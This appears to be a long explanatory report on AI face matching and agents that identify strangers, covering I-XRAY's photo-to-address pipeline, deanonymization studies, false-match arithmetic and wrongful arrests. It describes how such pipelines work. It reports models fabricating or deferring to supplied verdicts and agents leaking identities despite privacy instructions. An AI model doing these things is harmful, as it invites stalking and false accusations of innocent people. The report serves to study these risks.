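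The experiment does not separate lasting features of a person, such as ears, from details of the occasion, such as the backdrop. A shared backdrop only shows that two photographs were taken in the same place, though that may be enough to find the right match among pictures from one event. Such details are little help in comparing the train photograph with the staff portrait, because the backgrounds differ and the clothes probably do too. Another passenger in a similar green coat could also be matched by mistake.

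Permanent marks are better evidence than clothing if a model can compare them accurately. The forehead-crease paper tested a similar ability by showing models only the lines on people's foreheads, in 50 pairs from the same person and 450 from different people. GPT-4o did best of the general models, with an equal error rate of 25.44 per cent. A conspicuous scar should be easier to compare than faint lines, but the result gives little reason to rely on a model's comparison of fine skin detail.

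A general model may also struggle if the picture comes from a security camera that films in infrared at night. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition*, Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2026) found that open models matched ordinary photographs to near-infrared ones, which resemble black-and-white pictures, better than to thermal images. A network adapted to these kinds of image outperformed the open models throughout.

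Because general and specialised models use different information, their errors can partly cancel out. Sony and colleagues merged BLIP2's similarity scores with AdaFace's and set the threshold so that only one in a million different-person pairs would pass. On IJB-C, merging raised the share of same-person pairs found from 73.17 to 85.81 per cent. The gain was largest where the specialised network was weak. ArcFace started at 83.05 per cent and reached only 85.89 per cent when merged with BLIP2. But on IJB-S, adding CLIP's scores cut AdaFace's result from 87.37 to 66.07 per cent. Adding GPT-4o or Grok-4 to AdaFace on a larger IJB-S sample brought no improvement.

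Several general models can also pool their answers. In experiments by Estrada-Real and colleagues, Gemma's equal error rate fell from 1.30 to 1.06 per cent when it received two other models' scores and explanations along with the photographs. But at the strictest setting, a false match rate of 0.01 per cent, it missed 30.52 per cent of the true pairs, compared with 21.38 per cent on its own.

### Comparison with people

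People recognise friends easily but are surprisingly poor at matching photographs of strangers. In the 40-pair version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard psychological test, participants average 81.3 per cent. Robin Kramer, a psychologist at the University of Lincoln, gave the same pairs to ChatGPT in what he described as an initial exploration, and reported a score of 92.5 per cent in an article carried by Stuff (2024). With only 40 pairs, ChatGPT's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 97 per cent, so the result does not prove that it was better than the average person.

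The Glasgow pictures are also fairly easy. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a paper on low-resolution faces, lists results for untrained people on harder tests. Sixty people averaged 66 per cent on a test with varied poses, lighting and expressions. The median score was 68 per cent on another test, for which researchers had chosen difficult pairs. On a test with Black and white faces, the medians ranged from 56 to 64 per cent. GPT-4o's 74.45 per cent on AdaFace's hardest pairs is higher than any of these scores, but the pairs were different, so the model can't be ranked against people on these results.

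Work experience does not guarantee skill at matching faces. Carragher and Hancock (2022) summarise research in which passport officers as a group did no better than untrained people, and individual officers scored from 57 to 95 per cent. Natural ability matters more. In *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers*, London police officers with an exceptional talent for faces, known as super-recognisers, averaged 90.3 per cent on a difficult test, while students averaged 73.6 per cent. None of these studies tested a current AI model and trained forensic examiners on the same pairs of photographs.

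A person and a model may do better together. Kramer (2025), in *Fusing ChatGPT and human decisions in unfamiliar face matching*, combined people's answers with ChatGPT's and got better results than people working alone or simulated pairs of people. The passenger on the train would also be combining their judgement with a model's if an agent showed them the candidates. They have seen the woman, but she is a stranger, and their judgement is fallible too.

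### Whether the stated reasons can be trusted

A face recognition network gives only a score, while a vision-language model can add an explanation about noses and jawlines that readers may take for evidence. In 2025, Sony and colleagues found GPT-4o's explanations detailed and often accurate, but one of their experiments shows that the model can easily be led to justify a conclusion it is given. They used 200 pairs of photographs from the LFW dataset, 100 of which the face recognition network AdaFace had got wrong. GPT-4o was right on all 200 when asked neutrally whether the two people were the same. When the question included AdaFace's score and verdict and asked for an explanation, GPT-4o was right on only 16 of the 100 pairs that AdaFace had got wrong. In some answers it listed real differences between two faces but still called them a match. A high rank in a face search might influence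 an agent in the same way, though the experiment did not test that.

Explanations can also look more exact than they are. Grok-4's explanation of why two LFW photographs showed different people included nasal proportions to one decimal place and a difference in hair follicle density. LFW photographs are 250 pixels wide, far too coarse to show hair follicles.

On the harder IJB-S pairs, Sony and colleagues found in their 2026 study that even correct verdicts often came with features that the photographs did not show or could not confirm. They also tested how much the wording of an explanation reveals about the pair:

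likelihood ratio = probability of such a text for a same-person pair ÷ probability of such a text for a different-person pair

A ratio well above 1 means the text resembles explanations written for true matches. Explanations became easier to tell apart when the model was also given a face recognition system's score and verdict. But the researchers warn that the ratio does not measure whether a description fits the photographs, since a text can be typical of a true match and still contain invented details.

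Models have the same problem when comparing images of other things. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), a test of how models compare images in general, documents cases in which a model noticed a real difference but misdescribed it, for example by calling a change of colour a change of position. In other cases a model answered yes both when asked whether two pictures were the same and when asked whether they were different.

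Even an accurate explanation can support a wrong answer. Estrada-Real and colleagues describe a case in which Gemma gave two different people a similarity of 0.92, citing their nearly identical eyes, noses and mouths. The two did look alike, but the explanation included no estimate of how many other people share those features, and that number determines whether the resemblance is meaningful evidence of a match.

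Written reasons are more useful for catching gross mistakes. In one difficult comparison with several people in the pictures, two models gave low scores. Gemma, which had the photographs and the other models' explanations, detected that they had compared the wrong people, but still lowered its own score to reflect their disagreement. A model could make the same mistake with the running club's group photograph by comparing the woman on the train with the wrong runner. If its explanation mentions the runner at the end of the second row, a reader can check whether it looked at the right face.

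## What does an AI agent add to a face search?

A face search engine lists web pages, but the user has to open them, compare the photographs and look for a name. An AI agent can do this for the user, and it can decide what to look up next if the first results are inconclusive.

### I-XRAY

In 2024, two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built I-XRAY, a system meant to automate this work, and posted a widely watched video of it on X. Henkel and Kremer describe a scene in which Ardayfio approaches a woman at Harvard's underground station, greets her by name and says he thinks they met through a local foundation. She smiles, says "Oh, yeah," and gets up. They had never met. Ardayfio's glasses had filmed her, and the software had found her details online.

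*I-XRAY*, Nguyen and Ardayfio's description of their own project, lists five parts. A camera in a pair of smart glasses took the picture. A face search engine found other photographs of the same face and returned the web addresses of the pages they appeared on. A large language model inferred the person's name, occupation and other details from those pages. A people-search site, which compiles public records, supplied a home address, a telephone number and the names of relatives. The last part used the telephone number to look up some digits of the person's US Social Security number.

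The system's builders considered it new because the whole process ran without a person, which recent language models had made possible. Face search services had already been available for years. The glasses made the video striking, but the builders wrote that a hidden camera or a discreet phone picture would have worked equally well, and that the system would have been just as dangerous without smart glasses.

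A language model helps because web pages have no common format. A staff directory may show twelve portraits with twelve names, while a race report may mention forty runners under one picture. A conventional program needs separate rules for each layout, but a language model can read all of them, infer which name probably belongs to the person in the picture, and connect a name in one article with the same name in another. People previously did this slow part of the search themselves.

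Nguyen and Ardayfio did not publish how many faces they tried, how many people they failed to find or how many they named wrongly. Their demonstration video contains only the encounters they chose to show, though 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*, the first report on the project, mentions that some of the people filmed were unsuspecting. A polite "Oh, yeah" from one of them is also weak evidence that the details were right. The description of the system includes no step for comparing the photographs found online with the one from the glasses. If the face search had ranked a lookalike first, the language model would presumably have read the lookalike's page, and the rest of the system would have returned the lookalike's address.

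The students never released the code. They said they built I-XRAY to make people aware of what was already possible and did not intend to sell it. They spent a month deciding whether to publish even the video. Ardayfio defended publishing it, arguing that the tens of millions of people who now knew such a tool could exist far outnumbered those who might misuse it. Withholding the code probably prevented some casual copying, but it cannot have been much of an obstacle to a competent programmer, since the two students had built the system from existing services in four days.

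### From a fixed sequence to a loop

I-XRAY carried out its steps in a fixed order. An agent chooses each step in the light of what it has found so far. Dai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleSearch-VL*, describe this process formally for an agent that answers questions about pictures. Before step t, the agent's state is

sₜ = (Q, I, Hₜ)

Q is the question, I is the set of pictures supplied with it, and Hₜ is the history of every earlier action and its result. Given this state, the model picks one of four actions: searching for text, searching for part of a picture, opening a page, or answering. After a search or a page visit, the result is added to the history and the model chooses again.

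Suppose someone gives such an agent a holiday snapshot and asks who made the statue in the background. A search for the whole picture might return other snapshots of crowded squares, so the agent first selects the region containing the statue and searches for that. Each result comes with a page title, an address and a thumbnail. The agent compares the thumbnail with the selected region before relying on the title, because a page about a similar statue in another city would give a coherent answer about the wrong statue. If the two match, the agent opens the page and extracts anything relevant, such as the sculptor's name. It can treat that name as a hypothesis and look for a second page that confirms or contradicts it, then either answer or keep searching.

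To measure what comparing thumbnails contributes, Dai and colleagues removed them from their agent's search results. The average score over four sets of questions fell by 2.5 points for one version of the agent and by 3.7 for another. This modest loss suggests that titles and page texts were often enough to reject a bad result. With faces, the agent would have to rely more on comparing images, because a page about a lookalike may contain nothing that conflicts with the photograph.

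*VisBrowse-Bench* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) includes a run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that shows the loop in practice. The agent received a poster for the film *Iron Man* and a question about an acclaimed 2023 film starring the person at the top right. It had to identify who played the character dressed in black in one of that film's scenes. The agent cropped the corner of the poster, recognised Robert Downey Jr. and guessed that the film was *Oppenheimer*. It confirmed this with a text search, then looked for pictures of the scene and opened an article to check the clothing.

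The model already knew the actor. To name the veterinary nurse on the train, the agent would also have needed a face search engine.

Biometric Update reports that InquiryIQ, a prototype research tool from Clearview AI, starts from the results of a police officer's face search, then searches the web, opens pages and runs face recognition on the photographs it finds. A picture on one page can therefore start another face search, which I-XRAY's fixed sequence did not allow. InquiryIQ organises its findings into what Clearview calls a "Candidate Graph" of possible identities and associates, and compiles possible addresses, employers, aliases and arrest histories. Clearview says it has no plans to release the tool in its current form.

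How an agent learns to stop also matters. Dai and colleagues trained theirs partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a higher reward. Their reward was

reward = 0.5 × (1 if every step had the correct format, otherwise 0) + (1 if the final answer was correct, otherwise 0)

A correct answer in the proper format earns a reward of 1.5. A wrong answer and an admission that the search found nothing both earn 0.5, so an agent trained this way loses nothing by guessing. This does little harm when the questions are about statues, but it is poor training for an agent that may have to conclude that a stranger cannot be found. Other developers may use rewards that penalise wrong answers.

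### How well image-searching agents do

Several research groups have built sets of questions that an agent can answer only by searching with pictures. For *MMSearch-Plus*, Tao, Teng and colleagues (2025) collected 311 questions, mostly about frames from online videos and figures from research papers. They chose pictures that a direct image search could not resolve. An agent might have to work out the date of an esports broadcast from small details on the screen, or tell which of several similar-looking matches a frame comes from. Zhang and colleagues wrote 169 questions, each requiring at least three steps and two pieces of visual evidence.

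The table shows how often models answered correctly from memory and how often they did so with a full set of search and cropping tools:

| Question set | Model | Without tools | With all tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSearch-Plus | o3 (OpenAI) | 15.1% | 37.6% |
| MMSearch-Plus | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 10.6% | 27.7% |
| VisBrowse-Bench | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 27.2% | 47.6% |
| VisBrowse-Bench | Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 21.3% | 41.4% |
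| VisBrowse-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 13.0% | 18.3% |

The questions are hard for people too. Human annotators with an ordinary browser and up to 20 minutes per question answered 22.8 per cent of MMSearch-Plus correctly, well below o3's score. All of these models have successors, so current agents probably do better.

Tools help a model only if it uses them well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 23.7 per cent with text search alone and did worse when it also had image tools. Tao and colleagues looked at ten questions that o3 answered correctly when it received image search results automatically but got wrong when it chose its own searches. In nine of them, o3 never searched for the image, apparently because it treated its first interpretation of the picture as correct. Failed runs typically contained more searches than successful ones.

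Tao and colleagues sorted Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors by cause. In 51.1 per cent of them, the agent never found the right page. In another 11.5 per cent, the model matched the picture to the wrong event from memory, then ignored contrary evidence or did not search at all.

Such an agent no longer requires a model from a leading laboratory. Dai and colleagues started with an open Qwen3-VL model with 30 billion parameters, which scored 14.1 per cent on the MMSearch-Plus benchmark with search tools. After about 27 hours of training on eight graphics processors, it scored 34.4 per cent, slightly higher than Google's much larger Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 33.5 per cent.

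None of these tests measures how well an agent can name private individuals. Tao and colleagues masked the faces and licence plates in their pictures, the published VisBrowse-Bench run is about film stars, and the agents had ordinary image search rather than face search. A score of 47.6 per cent therefore does not mean that an agent could name about half of all strangers. The tests show that agents can sustain an investigation through a dozen steps, and that their main weakness is finding the right page.

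### Linking evidence about one person

After retrieval, an agent may have a staff portrait, a race report and a few posts, and still need to work out whether they concern the same woman. In *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50 vision-language models on this task, called identity linkage. They were concerned that a model could work out which scattered pictures and documents belong to one person and build a profile from them.

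To avoid exposing anyone, they invented 40 people. Each has ten pictures and a written description, with links between such things as a face, a name, an address and a medical condition. Four of the nine tasks test perception, for example whether a model notices a name or can read a card number. The other five test reasoning:

- deciding whether different pictures concern the same person
- inferring one private attribute from another
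- following a chain of clues, such as from a face to a place to an identity
- assigning known attributes to the right person across several samples
- connecting a text with a picture

Sun and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure, because a refusal gives the user nothing. For some models they also calculated accuracy on the questions that the model did answer. The difference is large, as these results for the reasoning tasks show:

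| Model | Score with refusals as failures | Accuracy when it answered | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.87 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.92 | 39% |
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 45% |

GPT-4o answered 61 per cent of the questions and was right on 92 per cent of those, and 0.61 × 0.92 gives its score of 0.56. GPT-5 usually links evidence about a person correctly when it answers, which is not apparent from the first column alone. The second column may overstate the models' ability, however, since a model could have refused the harder questions more often. Refusals also depended on factors unrelated to privacy. GPT-5 refused about 30 per cent of the tasks when set to reason briefly and 68 per cent when set to reason at length, and at the middle setting it refused more often in Chinese than in English.

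These scores come from tests that were simpler than a real search. The researchers gave each model the evidence, so no model had to find it, and invented people leave fewer stray or contradictory traces than real ones. Some tasks were also small. The English scores for connecting texts with pictures are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the task had only 27 questions and that each answer moved the score by almost four points. Sun and colleagues leave searching outside databases and having agents collect evidence to future work.

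### Agents that identify the authors of anonymous text

Researchers have measured the whole process of identifying a person, including retrieval, when it starts from text. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (January 2026), Li examined interviews with scientists about how they used AI in their research. Anthropic had removed identifying details before publishing the interviews. Using widely available models with web search, Li linked six of 24 interviews to specific scientific works, and in some cases to a single person.

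Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested the idea on more people. They needed anonymous profiles whose owners they could verify, so they took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, handles and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to work out who the person was. It named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no name for the rest. Two measures describe the result:

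precision = correct names ÷ all names given = 226 ÷ 251 ≈ 90 per cent

recall = correct names ÷ all people searched for = 226 ÷ 338 ≈ 67 per cent

Each profile cost between one and four dollars, and the agent did in minutes what could take an investigator hours. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were much easier to identify than most anonymous users because they had never tried to hide. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, recall was between 25 and 52 per cent. Among 33 of the interviewed scientists, the agent appeared to name nine correctly and named two wrongly, though the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

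Another experiment by Lermen and colleagues comes close to isolating what a model adds to a similarity search. They converted each Hacker News and LinkedIn profile into a list of numbers and looked for the nearest neighbours, much as a face search engine does with face templates. With a threshold strict enough for 99 per cent precision, this search alone found 4.4 per cent of the true matches. When a language model also examined the top candidates and reasoned about which one fitted, the share rose to 45.1 per cent. Every account in the experiment had a match in the collection, which can't be assumed for a stranger.

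In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) then looked at where such agents succeed and fail. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves publicly on a Reddit forum. A language model wrote an invented interview with each person, based on public information. They removed names and other direct identifiers and kept the original forum out of the search results. They tested 15 combinations of model and settings, most of which could make up to ten searches per interview. The best five identified 47.0 to 48.3 per cent of the people, taking an average of 41 to 258 seconds per person.

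Finding the person was harder than recognising them. Once the right person appeared in the search results, the agents named them correctly in 91.2 per cent of cases, but even the most successful combination got the right person into its results for only 53.3 per cent of the interviews. Its overall accuracy is roughly the product of the two:

share identified ≈ share found by search × share recognised once found ≈ 0.533 × 0.912 ≈ 0.49

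The measured figure for that combination was 48.1 per cent. The approximation leaves out memory, which also helped agents identify people. Three open models identified between 15 and 28 per cent of the people without any search. Some agents typed the right name into their first query, before seeing any results, and used the search only to check a name they had recalled.

The agents' stated confidence helped show which names were correct. For the six strongest combinations with search, between 18 and 45 per cent of all proposed names were correct, compared with between 89 and 97 per cent of those marked as high confidence. Some other models' confidence ratings were much less reliable. When the right person was in the results but an agent chose someone else, it named a specific, unrelated person in 81.6 per cent of cases.

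Wen and Li also instructed the agents to protect privacy. On a sample of 143 interviews, average accuracy fell from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent. But of the responses that withheld a name, 37 per cent came after the agent had already retrieved it, and 58 per cent still gave distinguishing details about the person, such as their employer and field of research.

Agents have had similar success with other kinds of data. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026), an agent starting from records of people's movements correctly named 18 of 43 people and misnamed one. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a well-known set of anonymous Netflix film ratings. With very few ratings per person, the agents matched 79.2 per cent of the identities, compared with 56.0 per cent for an older matching method. In the same study, agents sometimes linked data to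 a real person during ordinary tasks, without being asked to identify anyone.

### After the name

I-XRAY's last two parts started from a name and looked up fixed kinds of record. An agent can search much more widely. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, gave an agent only the names and affiliations of 30 computer scientists, who had consented to the test. They then checked every fact that it reported:

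| Investigator | Average time per person | Facts found | Facts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 70 | 92% |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 minutes | 96 | 93% |
| Human experts | 18 minutes | 15 | 100% |

The cost was under three dollars per person. The people made no mistakes, but they found less than a quarter as much as either agent. The agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro also did the reverse of a face search, finding an authentic photograph of the right person in 83 per cent of cases. Chen and colleagues chose computer scientists because so much reliable information about them is public. A profile of the nurse would be shorter, but it might include her home town and when she goes running.

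### What carries over to photographs

The saving in labour carries over most clearly from text investigations to face searches. Opening pages, comparing facts and discarding candidates is much the same work in both, and agents now do it in minutes for a few dollars. People who would not have made the effort themselves might now try to identify a stranger. The passenger on the train would be unlikely to spend an evening reading about a dozen women who resemble the one in the opposite seat, but an agent could read those pages within two stops.

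The large gain from examining candidates carries over less well to face search, because it depends on how much information there is to check. A profile built from years of forum posts may include a profession, former employers, a city and several hobbies, and each can confirm or exclude a candidate. The train photograph shows a face, an approximate age, a green coat and perhaps a hint of the train line. If one candidate works at a clinic along that line and another lives on a different continent, the agent has a good reason to prefer the first. If both live nearby, it has to rely mostly on the faces, and general models still make many errors with lookalikes.

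A model's memory would help very little with a face search, since the model is unlikely to have memorised a private individual's face. The people in the text experiments, unlike the nurse, had also put a good deal about themselves online, on LinkedIn, on Reddit or in research papers. The success rates from these experiments would therefore probably overstate an agent's chance of identifying her if it had to rely on ordinary web searches.

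In one respect, though, a photograph is a better starting point than text. An agent that works from text needs a combination of facts that fits only one person, and has to turn them into a query that brings up the right page. A face search engine needs only one labelled photograph of the person in its index. Where it has one, the search may succeed more often than Wen and Li's best agent, which had a 53.3 per cent success rate with text.

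No published study appears to have measured the whole route from a private individual's photograph to a name. Research on related questions is scarce too. In *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) found that only 0.2 per cent of the published research they examined dealt with how AI systems gather scattered personal details. A proper test would need consenting private individuals, new photographs of them taken in everyday conditions, and a record of which participants already had a labelled picture online. It would also need participants with no such picture, for whom the only correct result is no name.

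## How often would such an agent name the wrong person?

Nobody has measured how often agents that name strangers get the name wrong. Simple arithmetic can still show what the error rate depends on, starting with the size of the search engine's index.

### Why false matches grow with the index

Suppose a face search engine compares the photograph of the woman on the train with N faces of other people, and each comparison has the same small chance of producing a false match. The average number of wrong candidates per search is then

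expected false candidates = N × false match rate

With a false match rate of one in 100 million, searching an index of 1 million faces produces an average of 0.01 false candidates, so about 99 searches in 100 return no wrong person. Searching an index of 1 billion faces produces an average of 10 false candidates, because the algorithm makes a thousand times as many comparisons with the same chance of error in each.

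NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives a related formula for the chance that a search returns at least one wrong person:

chance of at least one false candidate = 1 − (1 − false match rate)ᴺ

This is about 1 per cent for the smaller index and 99.995 per cent for the larger one. A significant minority of search algorithms don't follow the formula, because they adjust their scores so that a larger index doesn't produce more false positives. An operator can get a similar effect by raising the threshold as the index grows, but the search then misses more true matches.

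False match rates also differ between demographic groups, so NIST calculates the expected number of false candidates from each group and adds them up. If the index held 100 million faces from the woman's demographic group, and the false match rate within that group were one in 10 million, that group alone would supply 10 false candidates. In federal tests in 2019, some software misidentified Asian and Black people up to 100 times as often as white men, according to The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025).

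Companies count photographs rather than people, so ten false candidates could be ten pictures of one lookalike. An agent might then treat the same name on ten pages as confirmation, although all ten pages show the same lookalike. When a VICE reporter searched for their own face on PimEyes in 2021, it returned 376 results. Some showed the reporter, including a nightclub photograph they had never known about, but hundreds showed lookalikes.

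### A worked example

The numbers in this example are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic. The index holds 1 billion other faces and the false match rate is one in 100 million, so the search returns an expected 10 false candidates. The chance that the woman is in the index is 0.6, and if she is, the search has a 0.9 chance of finding her. The expected number of right candidates is therefore 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, or about 5 per cent of all candidates.

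The agent then compares the photographs, accepting 90 per cent of right candidates and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Finally, it checks the context, such as whether a candidate works near that train line, and accepts 80 per cent of right candidates and 2 per cent of wrong ones.

| Stage | Right candidates left | Wrong candidates left | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | 0.54 | 10 | 5% |
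| After the visual check | 0.486 | 1 | 33% |
| After the context check | 0.389 | 0.02 | 95% |

Each check multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by the ratio of its two acceptance rates. The visual check multiplies them by 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 and the context check by 0.8 ÷ 0.02 = 40:

final odds = (0.54 ÷ 10) × 9 × 40 ≈ 19 to 1

Most of the improvement comes from the context. Without it, two out of three candidates that passed the visual check would be wrong.

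### Lookalikes and dependent checks

The 95 per cent figure is too optimistic because the calculation treats the visual check as independent of the search. The check might be 90 per cent accurate on random pairs of strangers, but the search picked these ten faces out of a billion because they resemble the woman on the train. They are the hardest faces for the check to tell apart from hers, and Grok-4 did badly on such pairs in the test described earlier.

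If the visual check accepts half of the wrong candidates, five survive it instead of one. The context check reduces those five to 0.1 on average, and the share of remaining candidates who are the right person falls to about 80 per cent. For somebody with only a one-in-ten chance of being in the index, the same process would give 39 per cent.

Specialised software has trouble with such pairs too. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) describes a study in which four leading face recognition tools very often accepted lookalikes as the same person.

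Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, measured how the size of an index affects people's judgement. They had 104 students learn a man's face by sorting photographs of him and others. After a short break, each student looked at six photographs, one at a time, and said whether any of them showed the man. Most lineups did not include him. In those, five photographs showed men who looked moderately like him, and the sixth was the closest match a face recognition network had found in an index of mugshots.

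| Photographs in the index | Similarity score of the closest match | Students who correctly said the man was absent | Students who picked the closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.18 | 58.7% | 8.2% |
| 5,000 | 0.25 | 56.3% | 8.7% |
| 24,000 | 0.41 | 37.5% | 20.2% |

Students who wrongly picked someone were also more confident with the largest index than with the middle one (6.2 against 5.4 on a ten-point scale), though not significantly more than with the smallest. The exact figures are tentative because the experiment used only eight target faces, all of Black men. The largest index also came from a later version of the mugshot collection, so its size may not explain the whole increase. Finally, the students worked from memory, whereas an agent can compare photographs side by side.

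Other research that Argueta and colleagues review supports the general pattern. As an index grows, wrong candidates score higher, while true matches score about the same. Professional examiners were correct about 70 per cent of the time when they compared a photograph with the eight most similar faces from more than a million passport pictures. More accurate search algorithms made the examiners' task harder because they returned more convincing wrong candidates.

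The context check can also be weaker than the example assumes. "Lives near the train line" excludes nearly everyone in a worldwide index, but would exclude few candidates if the engine mostly covered local websites. If the check let through 10 per cent of wrong candidates instead of 2, the share of remaining candidates who are the right person would fall from 80 to 44 per cent.

### When the person is not in the index

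If no page in the index shows the woman, every candidate that passes the checks is wrong, and stricter checks can only reduce how many pass. In the example, she is missing from the index in 40 per cent of searches, and in another 6 per cent she is in the index but the search misses her. The only correct answer in both cases is "not found".

An agent that always named its best candidate would therefore be wrong in at least 46 per cent of searches, since there is almost always some wrong candidate to name. If it named only people who passed both checks, a wrong candidate would pass in about 2 per cent of searches, or nearly 10 per cent if the visual check accepts half of the lookalikes. Being able to give no name, called abstention, makes more difference here than any likely improvement in comparing faces.

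When to abstain depends on the cost of a mistake. If a wrong name does c times as much harm as a right name does good, naming somebody is worthwhile only when

probability that the name is right > c ÷ (c + 1)

For c = 9, the minimum is 90 per cent, so the agent should withhold a candidate with an 80 per cent chance of being right. To apply this rule, the agent needs well-calibrated confidence, meaning that about 90 per cent of the names it rates as 90 per cent certain should be correct.

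No published study appears to have measured how often agents with face search decline to name anyone, or how well their confidence matches their accuracy. The nearest evidence is from the experiments with anonymous text, where high confidence was a good sign that the strongest agents were right, but a much less reliable sign for some others. Tao and colleagues concluded in 2025 that image-searching agents also had difficulty keeping a verifiable chain of evidence over many steps.

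A reporter for Indicator, a publication for online investigators, used Google Lens and Google's AI Mode to try to identify people in videos. Lens often replied that results for people were limited. AI Mode answered more readily but made more mistakes, including misidentifying the former Univision anchor Jorge Ramos as CNN's Anderson Cooper, who looks quite different. Lens's refusals come from a policy against naming people, however certain the match, so they don't show that it can recognize when a match is uncertain.

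### Wrongful arrests

The best-documented mistakes come from police work, in which a detective checks a face search result as an agent would. The Washington Post examined detailed records from 23 US police departments and found that 15 had arrested people without independent evidence connecting the suspect to the crime. The newspaper knew of eight wrongful arrests after face searches. By June 2026, 15 cases were known, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because police rarely disclose that they used a face search and most departments keep few records.

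Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026) describes a lawsuit over the false identification of Robert Dillon. In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a young girl to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. According to the lawsuit, an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a screen, and an investigator later used the grainy pictures for a face search. The investigator reported a "93% match" to Dillon, who lived about 300 miles away. A restaurant employee then picked Dillon's photograph from a lineup.

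The suspect had been picking up an order placed in advance, but the lawsuit alleges that police never asked McDonald's for the account or payment records. The ACLU, which represents Dillon, says police also withheld evidence in his favour from the court: an employee had called the suspect a regular customer, and a search of licence plate readers had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby. Prosecutors dropped the charges after his lawyer showed that he had been at work that day.

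The "93%" was a similarity score, not a probability, and NIST notes that larger indexes tend to produce higher scores because they contain more people who look alike. The Florida system holds about 40 million photographs, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. At the false match rate in the worked example, each search would return an average of 0.4 false candidates. But investigators often search without a threshold, so the system returns the closest faces however poor the match. Blurred pictures also make false matches more likely.

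Simple checks would have cleared other people as well:

- Jalil Richardson spent nearly three months in jail over a stolen car sold in Jacksonville. The software had rated him an 85 per cent match, but time cards showed that he was at work when the sale took place, and he lived 400 miles away, as Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports.
- Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, was in jail for more than five months over bank fraud in North Dakota. Sottile (2026), in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, reports that police in West Fargo had used Clearview AI to search with the picture on a fake identity card. Detectives in Fargo wrongly assumed that their colleagues had also submitted the surveillance photographs. Her bank records showed that she had been in Tennessee.
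- Nijeer Parks was arrested for robbery in New Jersey although DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to another suspect, according to The Washington Post.

Investigators sometimes overlooked visible differences. Yu and Wessler of the ACLU mention a man with tattoos covering both arms, a woman who was eight months pregnant, and a man eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect.

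Most of these investigations included a second check, but it depended on the first. Thubron reports in *Grandmother spent six months in jail after AI facial recognition misidentified her* that a Fargo investigator compared Lipps' driving licence and social media pictures with the suspect and decided that her face, build and hairstyle matched. Lineups have the same weakness, because the software has already selected someone who resembles the culprit. "Of course they're going to pick him," Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told The Washington Post.

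A correct face match can also lead to the wrong person. Jason Vernau was the man in the surveillance video from a Miami bank, but he was there to cash a legitimate cheque. The bank had sent police the wrong clip, and they arrested him without checking the time of his transaction. In another case, an offender posing as somebody else sent an undercover officer photographs of a Jacksonville supermarket manager. Police identified the manager from the photographs and arrested him, according to The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026). Better face recognition would not have prevented either arrest. An agent could similarly name the wrong person if a dating profile used stolen pictures.

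### People wrongly named online

Police have rules about corroboration, even if they ignore them, but people who name strangers online often have none. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, volunteers used PimEyes and other methods to identify participants. They named some correctly but also accused a firefighter who had been several states away, VICE reports.

In another case from the same day, a PimEyes search linked a bearded man at a Los Angeles rally to a car dealership's staff page. Users spread his name and accused him of attacking a woman, and within hours the dealership announced that he no longer worked there. He apparently did not deny being in the pictures, but it was less clear what he had been doing, and a face search could not establish that. The woman first called him her hero, then said he might have hurt her more than he helped.

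AI can also introduce an error before any search begins. In January 2026 a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that social media users then shared a picture of the agent without the mask, apparently generated by xAI's chatbot Grok. Experts told NPR that AI cannot unmask people. It invents the covered part of the face, so a face search that used the picture could find people who resembled the invented face rather than the agent.

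The name Steve Grove circulated with the picture, though it was unclear where the name came from. NPR found that at least two men with that name, neither connected to the shooting, became targets of public anger. One, a gun shop owner in Missouri, woke to find his Facebook page under attack. A wrong name can harm anyone who has it, even someone whose face has never appeared in a search result.

### Why a well-written case can mislead

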